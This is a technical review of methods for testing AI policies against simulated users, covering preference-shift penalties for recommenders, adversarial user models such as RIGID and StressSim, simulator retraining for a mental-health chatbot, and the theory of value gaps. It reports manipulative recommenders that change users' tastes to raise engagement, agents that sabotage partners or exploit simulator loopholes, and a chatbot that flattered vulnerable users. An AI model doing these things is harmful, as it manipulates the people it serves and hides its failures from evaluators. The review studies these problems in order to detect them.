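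Real change also seems to slow down and reverse. The people who moved furthest in PersuasionTrace did so early and then drifted back. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A simulator in which every change is permanent, like the one behind the political recommender of Kasirzadeh and Evans, can therefore model the effect of each article correctly but still get the change over a year wrong. These follow-up figures also provide a limit on how much of a simulated change should last if the user hears nothing more.

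Pohl and colleagues expect errors to build up for another reason, which they call simulation drift. The quality of their copies depended on the first rating they received. In a simulation with many rounds, each round after the first starts from ratings the model itself produced. Eventually the models would be working from the kind of unrealistic starting points at which they failed. The experiment covered a single round, so this is a prediction. It is a reason to check the whole distribution of opinions after every round, not only the size of each change.

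### Comparing a path with one that seems safe

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares the whole path of a user's preferences under a recommender with a path the researchers consider safe, rather than limiting each step. They propose two safe paths. In one, the user's preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, the "natural" shift, preferences develop as they would if the recommender chose items at random.

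The comparison uses the items the user actually picked:

distance = sum over all steps of (value of the item to the user now − value of the same item to the user on the safe path)

Suppose a recommender slowly changes someone's tastes, so that this difference grows by 0.05 at each step, from 0.05 after the first to 0.50 after the tenth. The sum over the ten steps is 2.75. If the person's tastes instead shift by 0.05 once and then stay there, the sum is 0.50. A limit of 0.05 per step would allow both changes, but the sum separates a continuing drift from a small change.

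Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose rules of behaviour they knew. In one region of tastes, users chose more predictably and were easier to please, so a recommender could do better by pushing them there. One recommender optimised only for the next choice, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole run. A third, also trained with reinforcement learning, was rewarded for pleasing the user as they were at the time, as they had been at the start, and as they would have become naturally. The figures are totals over a run.

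| Recommender | Value to the user as changed | Value by starting tastes | Value by natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the safe paths in its reward | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender had the most engaged users, but only because it had changed what they liked. By their original tastes, its recommendations were worth almost nothing. Adding the safe paths to the reward removed most of the difference. It also lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30% that Carroll and colleagues call slight.

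Carroll and colleagues repeated the test with a user model learned from logs, as an engineer would have to do in practice. The learned model overestimated the worst recommender's value by natural tastes, putting it at 1.48 when the true figure was −1.83. For the recommender with the safe paths in its reward, the estimate was 4.41 and the true figure 4.43. The learned model still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but an engineer using a fixed cut-off of zero would have approved the manipulative one.

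A large distance from the natural path could mean either manipulation or a simulator loophole, because Carroll and colleagues designed the measure to flag unwanted changes, not unrealistic ones. Researchers also need the human percentiles to tell the two apart. If a path is far from the natural one but within the range that real people cover over the same period, manipulation is a serious possibility. If it is outside that range, the researcher should suspect the simulator first, though a few real people might go that far.

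Carroll and colleagues concede that their list of safe paths is incomplete and that the method will penalise some harmless policies. For example, it would penalise a recommender that introduces someone to jazz, because this moves them away from both paths. The "natural" path relies on random recommendations, which also influence people.

A company could at least measure the natural path in real people. Live traffic under a random policy, like Alibaba's on Taobao, would show how choices shift when nobody is steering them, but it would not show preferences directly. Carroll and colleagues infer preferences from choices by assuming a fixed rule for how people choose, and an error in that rule could be mistaken for a change in taste.

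## RIGID: adversarial users trained to stay human-like

A limit drawn from human data is applied to a simulated response after the simulator has produced it, but an adversarial user model needs such a limit during the search. Its only aim is to be the worst possible partner for one policy, which does not require it to behave like a human. RIGID, a method for testing robots that help people, adds this requirement by penalising the adversary whenever it stops moving like a reference human.

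### Adversaries without a realism constraint

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and, like any player, could only place a stone or pass. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet it loses to human amateurs. An earlier version beat KataGo when KataGo played without search. It lured KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points.

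In Go this is a fair test because opponents want to win and may play any legal move, so a loss in a bizarre game still counts against KataGo. Human experts learned the later strategy and beat several superhuman programs with it. But someone who is being helped wants the help to succeed, while an adversary playing that person can refuse to cooperate.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, describe how misleading this can be. In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and a score. To find different styles of play, researchers train agents to score highly with themselves and badly with each other. In one small kitchen, such agents scored 240 with themselves and 1.25 with each other. The low score came from agents standing in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner couldn't finish any dishes, not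 from incompatible styles. When Lauffer and colleagues ruled out sabotage, the agents scored 240 with each other too.

*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang et al., 2025) describes agents that learn a secret handshake and sabotage any partner who doesn't return it. A simulated customer trained only to make a booking agent fail could learn something similar, or could never say where it wants to go.

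### What the adversary is paid for

*Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) tested RIGID on a simulated robot arm attached to a chair. The person in the chair has an itch in one of two places on their arm, and only they know which. The robot earns reward for scratching the itch and loses reward for touching the body elsewhere. It succeeds if it keeps contact with the itch for 25 of the 100 time steps in a session of about 15 seconds.

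He et al. trained a simulated human and a robot together, rewarding both for relieving the human's itch, and then froze the human's policy. This *synthetic human* is the reference for natural behavior. They trained a robot policy to help it, and that policy succeeded nearly every time.

RIGID then trains a new human policy, the adversary, to maximise

−R − λ × D

R is the reward the robot earns with this adversary, and D measures how far the adversary's motion departs from the synthetic human's. The weight λ sets how heavily the adversary is penalized for that departure. When λ is 0, the adversary works only against the robot. As λ grows towards infinity, the adversary comes to copy the synthetic human, and the robot does well.

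Suppose the adversary can choose among three motions, with invented figures for R and D. Ordinary movement gives R = 100 and D = 0, lifting the elbow at a bad moment gives R = 40 and D = 0.2, and thrashing gives R = −50 and D = 0.9.

| λ | Ordinary movement | Lifted elbow | Thrashing | Adversary's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | −40 | 50 | Thrashing |
| 100 | −100 | −60 | −40 | Thrashing |
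| 200 | −100 | −80 | −130 | Lifted elbow |
| 500 | −100 | −140 | −400 | Ordinary movement |

The lifted elbow is the useful discovery because a real person might do it and the robot handles it badly. The adversary lifts its elbow only when λ is between about 129 and 300. A researcher who tried just λ = 100 and λ = 500 would conclude that the robot fails only with people who thrash.

### How the discriminator measures unlikeness

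Nobody can write down a formula for how human a movement looks, so RIGID learns D from examples. A discriminator sees motions from both the synthetic human and the adversary, and learns to give the first a score near −1 and the second a score near +1. If it learns perfectly, its score for a motion is

(a − h) / (a + h)

where a is how often the adversary makes the motion and h is how often the synthetic human does. A motion that both make equally often scores 0. One that the adversary makes three times as often scores 0.5, and one that the synthetic human never makes scores 1. D is the average of the squared scores over the adversary's motions, so these three would contribute 0, 0.25 and 1.

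The adversary and the discriminator train alternately, each adapting to the other. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) uses similar adversarial training to make simulated users more realistic, but does not reward them for causing failures.

### The frontier and the area under it

RIGID trains adversaries at many values of λ. He and colleagues could have set a plausibility bound by fixing a maximum for D, but they saw no principled way to pick the number. They plot each adversary's naturalness on the horizontal axis and its failure score on the vertical axis. Naturalness is the share of the adversary's motion that the discriminator attributes to the synthetic human. The failure score is the robot's reward, flipped so that lower reward scores higher and scaled to run from 0 to 1.

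An adversary drops out if another one is at least as natural and makes the robot fail more. The remaining adversaries form the *natural-adversarial frontier*. For a good robot, this frontier is a steeply falling curve, because only very unnatural behaviour can make the robot fail. The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and a smaller area means a more robust robot.

The area doesn't show at which levels of naturalness a robot fails. Suppose one robot's frontier falls in a straight line from a failure score of 1.0 at naturalness 0 to 0.2 at naturalness 1, giving an area of 0.6. A second robot with a failure score of 0.6 at every level of naturalness has the same area, but its failure score is three times as high with people who move normally. He and colleagues also advise looking at the whole curve, since a single unusual human policy can still trigger dangerous behaviour. The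 area also depends on how they scaled the failure score, using the rewards they saw when they tried out good and bad motions by hand in virtual reality. Areas from different tasks are therefore not comparable.

RIGID builds the frontier in six steps:

1. Record the synthetic human and its robot in 40 sessions, ten minutes in all, as reference data.
2. Choose six values of λ between 0.00001 and 10, each about 16 times the one before.
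3. For each value, train an adversary and a discriminator in alternation.
4. Score every finished adversary for naturalness and failure.
5. Find the two values of λ between which naturalness jumps the most, and choose six new values between them.
6. Repeat, and after three rounds connect the outermost points.

The fifth step is needed because small changes in λ can make the adversary switch to a completely different motion, as the invented adversary does at 129. He and colleagues repeat the procedure from three random starting points, so each frontier requires training 54 adversaries and takes 648 CPU core-hours. The frontier is still approximate because a training run can miss the best adversary for its λ.

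### Four ways to train the robot

He and colleagues used the area to compare four training methods. The table gives the success rate for people who move naturally by the synthetic human's standard.

| Training method | Area under the frontier | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 0.630 | 100% |
| Training with three synthetic humans | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM, which trains on varied itch positions and learns to predict the person's movements | 0.668 | 95% |
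| Standard training, then more training on RIGID's failures | 0.473 | 100% |

The second and third methods are earlier attempts to make robots robust. He and colleagues write that such methods improve on standard training, but in their table PALM has a larger area than the baseline, so it is less robust by this measure, and it also succeeds less often. The table gives one figure per method and no margin of error. Two robots that differed only in the random seed of their standard training had different frontiers, so a gap of 0.038 may be due to chance, as may the 0.046 advantage of the method with three synthetic humans over standard training.

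The last method has the clearest advantage, with an area 25% below the baseline. He and colleagues picked the adversaries that had hurt the robot most at naturalness between 0.2 and 0.8, mixed them into 15% of its training and continued from where standard training had stopped. But RIGID supplied both the training adversaries and the test, so the improvement shows that the robot can learn to handle the kind of failures this search finds, not how it would handle failures the search misses.

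### Eight novices, one expert and fifteen judges

Two of the studies with people tested whether RIGID finds every failure. Eight people with no experience of the robot put on virtual-reality headsets and let two of the robots scratch their itch. Then an expert, who was one of the paper's authors, deliberately tried to make the robots fail. Every session fell below the frontier, so RIGID had found adversaries that were about as natural and made the robot do worse. The expert also found the robot with the larger area easier to break, simply by stretching out an arm, which sent the robot into an unstable spin.

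He and colleagues call this evidence that the frontier is exhaustive, which is too strong. If one person in a hundred moves in a way that RIGID never tried, a group of eight has only an 8% chance of including such a person. The novices had also just watched three sessions with the synthetic human and been told to make similar movements in their own way, which would have narrowed the variety of their movements.

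Another result in the same paper is further evidence that RIGID does not find every failure. When He and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a statistical measure of the distance between two sets of motions, the method did worse in some cases but found failures that the original had missed. They suggest that combining several measures of naturalness might work better than using any one of them, much as a varied ensemble of user models catches more errors than a uniform one.

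The third study tested whether people agree with the discriminator. Fifteen novices saw a reference session and then a pair of motions with similar naturalness scores, one from RIGID and one from a human user, and chose the one closer to the reference. They found little difference, as expected if the score is good. However, the judges compared still images of single moments, so they couldn't have noticed a motion that was odd only in its timing. With only fifteen people, the result is also weak evidence that there is no difference. In two smaller studies with five people each, He and colleagues used pairs that differed clearly on one axis and hardly at all on the other. They report that the participants' ratings of danger and of resemblance to the reference varied with the scores.

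### Turning the search on a manipulation finding

An auditor could run the same search on Kasirzadeh and Evans's political recommender by holding the trained policy fixed and training an adversarial reader to click as little as possible while behaving like a reference reader. If readers nearly identical to the reference make the three-phase strategy fail, for instance by calming down after a few articles, the manipulation finding depends on a detail of the simulator, whereas it is more robust if only very strange readers make the strategy fail.

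A manipulative policy earns high rewards from the people it harms, so an adversary that minimises reward would avoid them. Finding them requires a different first term in the objective. Replacing −R with a measure of harm, such as how far a user's preferences have moved from where they started, would give a frontier of realism against harm. This frontier would show how unusual a user has to be before the policy does serious damage.

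Either test is limited by the quality of its reference. He and colleagues acknowledge this in their study, where "natural" means resembling the one synthetic human the robot trained with. Synthetic humans trained from different random seeds move differently, so movement that is normal for one could look unnatural compared with another's. A real person with a tremor might also fail the test.

If the auditor of the political recommender takes the reference data from Kasirzadeh and Evans's own simulated readers, who never calm down and never close the app, the discriminator learns to treat staying polarised as human-like. An adversary is then penalised for calming down, the behaviour that would reveal that the strategy relies on a simulator loophole. Similarly, if the reference listener is a language model that gives in when someone repeats a sentence four times, an adversary can give in just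 as easily without penalty.

RIGID's method would also work with recordings of real people, as He and colleagues point out. Ten minutes of data was enough for one synthetic human and one arm. A reference for how people respond to persuasion would need many people, including enough of the rare ones whose views change a lot, because the discriminator treats whatever is missing from the reference as unnatural.

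The discriminator also judges each moment separately, with no memory of earlier ones. He and colleagues list this as a limitation because it leads the search towards strange positions and away from strange sequences. This may be tolerable for a robot, since the data for each moment include speeds and contact forces, but it is a serious gap for beliefs. Like a limit on each step, the discriminator would miss a belief that moves in one direction by small steps. It would also pass a user whose agreement with a claim flips between 0.30 and 0.80 at every message. An auditor would have to show it the whole conversation, or at least the change since the start, and also check the total change against limits from human data. He and colleagues warn that judging whole sequences makes the adversary harder to train.

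A naturalness score also depends on the discriminator that gave it, so a high score means that one particular classifier did not distinguish the simulated users from real ones. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that simulated users learn to fool each new discriminator and keep fooling older ones, while retrained discriminators can still detect the simulators' earlier output. Before relying on a high score, an auditor could freeze the adversary and train a new discriminator on its output.

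### Other ways to keep an adversary in bounds

Few researchers seem to have built directly on RIGID. Several have since constrained an adversary's behaviour without citing RIGID, and their constraints rule out different things.

Lauffer and colleagues require that the adversary be the best possible partner for someone. Blocking the plate dispenser fails this test because it is bad for every partner. Their search still found a serious weakness in an Overcooked agent that expected both cooks to circle the kitchen clockwise. The agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with an adversary that went anticlockwise. People might well walk anticlockwise, but the constraint doesn't guarantee that an adversary will behave like a person. For example, a customer who speaks only in code is an ideal partner for an agent that knows the code, but no real customer talks that way.

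Chaudhary and colleagues first train a generative model on recordings of simulated agents that cooperate, then freeze it. The adversary can only choose among the partners this model can produce, so it can't invent a handshake. When it was trained only to lower the score, it often chose useless partners, such as one that stood still in a corner. They therefore trained it to maximise *regret*, the score a partner gets with a copy of itself minus the score it gets with the agent in training. A partner that stands still scores zero in both cases, so its regret is zero and the adversary gains nothing by choosing it.

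They tested the resulting agent with 40 people. It scored 38% more than the previous best method in the harder of two kitchens, but did not differ significantly in the easier one. This is better evidence than He and colleagues had for their retrained robot, because the people came from outside the training loop. It supports the method as a way to train a good partner, but doesn't establish that each adversarial partner was realistic.

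*Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (Christie and Losey, 2025) describes a method for planning a robot's movements against a worst-case human. The designer can adjust how cautious the robot is, so that it doesn't prepare for unrealistic behaviour. As with λ, choosing the value of this setting requires a judgement about people.

### Difficult customers for language models

The closest counterpart to RIGID for conversation is StressSim, which Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, built to test customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer in three parts. One keeps track of the customer's goals, one plans the next message and one writes it. StressSim changes only the planner's instructions. After each round, a language model reads what happened in the best conversations and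 rewrites their instructions to make the agent fail more. The search uses 20 conversations per task, and its score for each is

−(share of subtasks the agent completed) − β × (1 if the conversation is invalid, otherwise 0)

StressSim counts a conversation as valid if the customer supplies all the information the agent needs and passes five yes-or-no checks on whether they sound natural, stay consistent, let the task progress, avoid repeating themselves and pursue the goal. Language models judge this from the whole conversation, so StressSim can detect odd sequences that RIGID's discriminator would miss.

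The formula has the same form as RIGID's, but β works differently from λ. The share of completed subtasks is at most 1, so with β = 5 the worst valid conversation scores −1 and the best invalid one scores −5. Any β above 1 ranks every valid conversation ahead of every invalid one, so the penalty acts as a plausibility bound rather than a trade-off. Sharma and colleagues found that raising β from 2 to 10 increased the share of valid first attempts from 90% to 98% and made the adversary weaker. Since both settings rank single conversations identically, the difference may be due to chance or to the rewriting model, which is given the scores.

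The RIGID paper also tested whether instructions that work against one agent work against another, using 50 retail tasks with five valid conversations each. The last column estimates the chance that four conversations in a row succeed.

| Agent | Customer's instructions | One conversation succeeds | Four in a row succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Standard | 58.8% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Optimised against GPT-5.4-nano | 45.6% | 18.4% |
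| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Optimised against Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38.4% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 48.0% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Optimised against GPT-5.4-nano | 48.8% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Optimised against Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.4% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Optimised against GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.2% | 11.2% |

Instructions optimised against GPT-5.4-nano or Gemini 3.8 Flash had no clear effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, but instructions optimised against GPT-5.6 Sol itself did. An agent that can handle the customers hardest for another agent may still fail with different ones, so the search has to start from scratch for each agent.

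Sharma and colleagues emphasise the last column, where Gemini's score falls by 69%. That measure is severe because, with five conversations per task, an agent gets 1 if all five succeed, 0.2 if four do and 0 if three or fewer do. The chance that a single conversation succeeds falls by 35%, which is still a large drop. The search doesn't always find the hardest valid customer. On another benchmark, MultiWOZ, Gemini's four-in-a-row score was 0.620 with StressSim but 0.160 with a hand-written customer who asks for unavailable services, and 98% of the hand-written customer's first attempts were valid.

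To check the validity judge, two people labelled 100 conversations using the judge's criteria. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68 between the judge and one person, 0.84 between the judge and the other, and 0.84 between the two people. Most disagreements arose because the judge was stricter about whether the customer had supplied the necessary information. The test shows that the judge applies the criteria much as people do, but it doesn't compare the simulated customers with real ones.

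In one published failure, a simulated customer books a restaurant table for Sunday at noon, then asks what time there is after 16:45 on Monday. The customer means a train, which nobody has mentioned. The agent, GPT-5.4-nano, cancels the table and books a new one for Monday at 17:00. One useful standard, from *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), is whether an AI system fails where a human would succeed. By that standard the agent is at fault, since most human clerks would ask what the customer meant before cancelling anything. But the part of StressSim that writes the customer's messages receives only the plan for the next message, not the conversation, so the missing word "train" may be an artefact of the simulator. Real customers can be that cryptic too, and how urgent this failure is depends on how often they are.

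The same problem affects searches that have no simulated customer. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) train language models to find prompts that make another model behave in a chosen way, such as giving a harmful answer. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a speaker from the research organisation Transluce argues that testers also need to know how likely such situations are in real use, and mentions realistic user simulators as one way to find out.

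*UserLM-R1* (2026) describes the reverse test, in which the agent is the adversary and the simulated customer is being tested. In 220 test cases, the agent uses eleven aggressive sales tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to money already spent, to make the customer abandon a goal or accept a bad deal. A simulated customer who always gives in would reward a manipulative agent for tactics that fail on most people. But false urgency works on some real customers, so a simulated customer who never gives in would also be unrealistic, and a manipulative agent tested only on such customers would look harmless.

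## Training the user model against an adversary

Penalties for uncertain predictions steer the policy around a simulator's faults without repairing them. Two recent projects instead retrain the simulator against an opponent to repair the faults. For a mental-health chatbot, the opponent was a classifier for telling simulated conversations from real ones. In a more theoretical study, which so far covers only tasks such as balancing a pole, the opponent is a policy that seeks out situations the simulator gets wrong.

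### Simulated users for Ash

Ash is a mental-health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI. In December 2025, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues described simulated users meant to expose the chatbot's mistakes before real users encounter them (*Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization*).

The team fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on up to 160,000 anonymised sessions from users who had agreed to share them. To play a particular person, the model receives that person's profile, summaries of three to five earlier sessions, some recent messages, and a summary of the session it is about to simulate. This last summary keeps the simulated user on topic, but it also includes how the conversation went with the original chatbot. If a new chatbot would lead people in a different direction, the summary may pull the simulated user back toward the original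 conversation.

Fine-tuning on more data made the simulated users more repetitive. As the training set grew from 40,000 to 160,000 sessions, the share of distinct word pairs in a session fell from 78.2% to 72.8%, compared with 86.1% for real users. Zhu and colleagues think the model was learning common phrases at the expense of rare ones.

To correct this, they trained a discriminator, a smaller Llama model, on 1,600 sessions, half of them real. After each user message, it estimates the probability p that the user is real. RIGID's discriminator scores single moments, but this one reads the whole conversation so far, so it can pick up repeated phrases and odd changes of subject. The accuracy of two of the team's discriminators rose from 53% and 54% after one message to 87% and 90% after 25.

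### From verdicts to a better simulator

Each simulated message gets a score for how far it moves the discriminator's estimate:

score = log(p after / (1 − p after)) − log(p before / (1 − p before))

A message that lowers p from 0.5 to 0.2 scores −1.39. Another wording that would have raised p to 0.6 scores 0.41. Because the score uses logarithms, progress that is harder to make scores higher. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 scores 0.75, while going from 0.50 to 0.55 scores 0.20.

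One round of the method, which the team calls DIAL, goes as follows:

1. The simulator holds new conversations with chatbots.
2. The team trains a new discriminator on these conversations and real ones.
3. At the messages with the highest and lowest scores, the simulator writes eight alternatives.
4. The program pairs the best alternative with a worse one, and keeps the pair only if the better one scores above zero and the worse one below.
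5. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a training method that learns from such pairs, makes the better wording more likely and the worse one less likely.

A round takes about 2.5 GPU-hours, versus 55 for the original fine-tuning. The team avoided ordinary reinforcement learning because a simulator that kept optimising against one discriminator would learn tricks that score well without being realistic. They write that using a fixed set of pairs "naturally prevents" this. The fixed set does limit how far the simulator can drift in one round, but each round still rewards any unrealistic behaviour that the current discriminator misses.

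### Three rounds of retraining

Zhu and colleagues report that the discriminators' accuracy fell from near-perfect to near-random after three rounds. A larger discriminator trained on more than 1,600 sessions might still have found differences.

They also compared how often the chatbot failed with simulated users and with real people. GPT-5 read whole conversations and marked the chatbot's messages for more than 35 kinds of failure, such as dismissive replies or missing crisis information. Some kinds count only if the user reacts. For example, the user has to correct an invented memory or become visibly frustrated by a circular conversation, so these failures go uncounted when a simulated user is too agreeable. With unmodified language models as users, between 0.98% and 2.54% of the chatbot's messages contained a failure, compared with 3.02% with real people and between 3.07% and 3.31% with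 the fine-tuned simulators.

A correct overall failure rate doesn't guarantee that a simulator can tell good chatbots from bad ones, so the team compared simulated and real failure rates across 14 chatbots. The table's last column measures how far the simulated mix of failure types differs from the real mix (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), where 0 means they are identical.

| Simulator | Distinct word pairs | Correlation with real failure rates | Difference in failure types |
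|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instructions only | 65.1% | 0.629 | 0.542 |
| Fine-tuned | 72.8% | 0.528 | 0.671 |
| After round 1 | 83.9% | 0.685 | 0.630 |
| After round 2 | 82.1% | 0.818 | 0.318 |
| After round 3 | 84.1% | 0.781 | 0.148 |

Before the adversarial rounds, Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator was worse than plain Llama in both of the last two columns, although they write that fine-tuned simulators beat unmodified models on all metrics. Fine-tuning had fixed the overall level of failure. The adversarial rounds then improved the comparison between chatbots, which matters more when choosing between policies.

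With only 14 chatbots, these correlations are imprecise. A measured 0.818 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.94, and 0.528 with one from about 0 to 0.83. Each row also comes from a single training run, so some of the change between rounds may be due to chance.

### A replayed experiment

The team also checked the simulator against an experiment on real users. They had trained three chatbots further on simulator data to reduce failures, but the training had mostly backfired.

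| Chatbot | Simulated failure rate | Real failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.65% → 3.25% | 2.71% → 3.56% |
| B | 2.42% → 2.87% | 2.32% → 2.64% |
| C | 1.78% → 2.13% | 1.54% → 1.42% |

Chatbot C got worse in simulation and slightly better with people, although Zhu and colleagues describe the trends as consistent for all three chatbots. Only chatbot A's change with people is statistically significant. The comparison also used the fine-tuned simulator from before the adversarial rounds, so it doesn't measure what those rounds added.

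None of the tests involved a chatbot that had learned to score well with the simulator. The three retrained chatbots did worse in simulation, so they hadn't learned to exploit it. The team leaves reinforcement learning on their simulator to future work. Until someone tries it, the correlation of 0.818 applies only to chatbots that weren't exploiting the simulated users.

The failure count would also be a poor way to detect manipulation, because it includes flattery only when the flattery is strong enough to feel unnatural or manipulative. A chatbot like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which pleased vulnerable users while encouraging their worst plans, might cause little visible frustration.

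### A game over the value gap

The *value gap* of a policy is the difference between the reward it earns in the simulator and the reward it earns in reality. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose to train simulators by making the largest such gap as small as possible. In the notation V(π, m) for the reward of policy π with simulator m, the objective is

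minimise over m: the maximum over π of | V(π, real) − V(π, m) |

One player picks the policy π with the largest gap, and the other adjusts the simulator m to shrink it.

The notification example shows how this differs from ordinary accuracy. If a policy can send either 5 or 20 notifications a day, the straight-line simulator's largest gap is 75 minutes, its overestimate of use at 20. A simulator that is always 10% too high has a largest gap of only 5 minutes. The straight line is more accurate on the logs, but the other simulator does better in the game.

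The objective uses an absolute value, so it counts underestimates as well as overestimates. A simulator in which nobody changes their mind would have a large gap for any policy that persuades real people. An uncertainty penalty only lowers predicted rewards, so it can't correct a simulator that underestimates them.

### What the first guarantee promises

The first guarantee in the paper concerns a game played in rounds. In each round, the adversary picks a policy and the learner offers a simulator. The learner then pays a penalty, which is larger the less probable the simulator had rated what really happened under that policy. The learner's *regret* is its total penalty minus the total that the best single simulator would have paid, judged in hindsight. If the regret per round shrinks towards zero, the average value gap falls to a level that depends on how good the best available simulator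 is. In symbols,

average gap ≤ γR / (1 − γ)^(3/2) × √(average penalty / 2)

Here R is the largest possible reward for one step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, so at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts 37% as much as an immediate one. Any policy can earn at most R / (1 − γ), which is 100R when γ = 0.99.

The fraction in front of the square root amplifies small errors. The term (1 − γ)^(−3/2) is about 32 at γ = 0.9, 1,000 at γ = 0.99 and about 32,000 at γ = 0.999.

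This makes the guarantee very weak for simulated people. At γ = 0.99, the limit on the gap is below 100R, the most a policy can earn, only if the penalty for a whole run is under about 0.02. But people are partly unpredictable, so even a perfect simulator incurs a penalty, which is 0.69 for predicting a single fair coin flip. The proof contains a tighter limit that excludes this unavoidable penalty, but calculating it requires the true probabilities.

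### How a one-in-a-thousand error reverses a ranking

Errors compound because each step is another chance to make one, and because a single error can spoil every later prediction.

In an invented example, an app earns 1 point for each pushy message its user receives. After each message, a real user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving for good, but the simulated user never leaves. The simulator matches real users on about 99.9% of steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the pushy policy is worth 100 points in the simulator but only 91 with real users.

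A gentler policy earns 0.95 points per message and never drives anyone away, so it is worth 95 in both the simulator and reality. The simulator ranks the pushy policy first (100 to 95), but the gentle one is better with real people (95 to 91). At γ = 0.9, the same error raises the pushy policy's value only from 9.91 to 10. Both values exceed the gentle policy's 9.5, so the simulator ranks the two correctly. A simulator that is safe for a policy planning about ten steps ahead may be unsafe for one planning a hundred ahead.

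### Searching for the worst policy

The maximum over all policies is hard to calculate directly, but Dann and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can search for it. They keep the real environment but replace the reward at each step with the simulator's prediction error for that step. A policy that maximises its total reward therefore leads to the situations where the simulator is most wrong.

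They call this a duality and describe the two problems as equivalent, but the theorem proves an upper limit:

largest value gap ≤ γ × L × largest total error that any policy can collect

L limits how sharply predicted future reward can change when the user's situation changes a little. If even a well-trained policy that seeks out error finds very little, no policy can have a large gap between simulated and real reward. But a large total error doesn't always mean a large gap. A simulated user who always picks the wrong emoji may add up to a large total error without affecting anyone's minutes of use, so the search can spend time on harmless faults.

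The prediction error comes from a *critic*, a neural network that learns to tell real next steps from simulated ones. The critic has much the same job as Ash's discriminator, but here the policy searches for situations where the critic can tell real steps from simulated ones, while Ash's simulated users talked to a fixed set of chatbots.

The policy acts in the real environment, the critic and the simulator learn from the results, and the policy then shifts towards situations where the critic still finds errors. With only this objective, the policy might keep collecting data on a robot that has already fallen over and is flailing, so the experiments on training policies add some of the ordinary task reward to keep it near competent behaviour.

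### Experiments on control tasks

All of the experiments concern control tasks, and the "real world" in them is itself a computer simulation. None involves people or language.

In five of these tasks, the team deliberately gave the simulators little training data from sensitive regions, where the physics changes abruptly, as when a foot hits the ground. The table shows the prediction error of an ordinary simulator and one trained against the adversary.

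| Task | Ordinary, everywhere | Adversarial, everywhere | Ordinary, sensitive regions | Adversarial, sensitive regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.178 | 0.081 |
| Reaching arm | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.100 |
| One-legged hopper | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.075 |
| Swimmer | 0.282 | 0.184 | 0.383 | 0.205 |
| Two-legged runner | 0.232 | 0.134 | 0.235 | 0.135 |

In the sensitive regions, the adversarial simulator's error was 1.5 to 2.2 times smaller. Its average error on the pendulum was worse, which Dann and colleagues attribute to the simulator shifting its limited capacity from easy regions to critical ones. But the ordinary simulator learned only from the initial, biased data, while the adversarial one could collect more data where it was failing, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain if the ordinary simulator had received as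 many extra samples chosen at random.

Another experiment is fairer in this respect. Both methods got one million steps in the real environment, and the ordinary one collected its data with a policy that only maximised reward. The team then trained new policies entirely inside the finished simulators and ran them in the real environment. Policies from the adversarially trained simulators came close to the best possible reward in all four tasks, while those from the ordinary simulators failed in three.

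The adversary probably helps mainly by choosing which data to collect, since the final simulator is a second one that the team fits to the same data in the usual way. Giving hard examples more weight can increase error. On the hopper, a version that gave them up to ten times the normal weight had an error of 0.119 in the sensitive regions, compared with 0.077 for a version that capped the weight at three times normal.

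### Looking real and being safe to optimise against

Ash's discriminator tests whether a simulated user looks real, while the game that Dann and colleagues propose tests whether a policy can exploit an error in the simulated user. Some faults show up in only one of these tests.

| Fault in the simulated user | Does it look real? | Can a policy profit from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the same phrases too often | No | Not if the reward is minutes of use |
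| Never leaves after a pushy message, though 1 in 1,000 real users does | Almost always | Yes |
| Goes from 3% to 92% belief when someone repeats one sentence | No | Yes, if the reward is persuasion |

A discriminator can barely detect the second fault. In a session of 25 pushy messages, a real user has a 2.5% chance of leaving, so a discriminator with no other clue would be right about 51% of the time, which is near random. Yet this fault reversed the ranking of the pushy and gentle policies.

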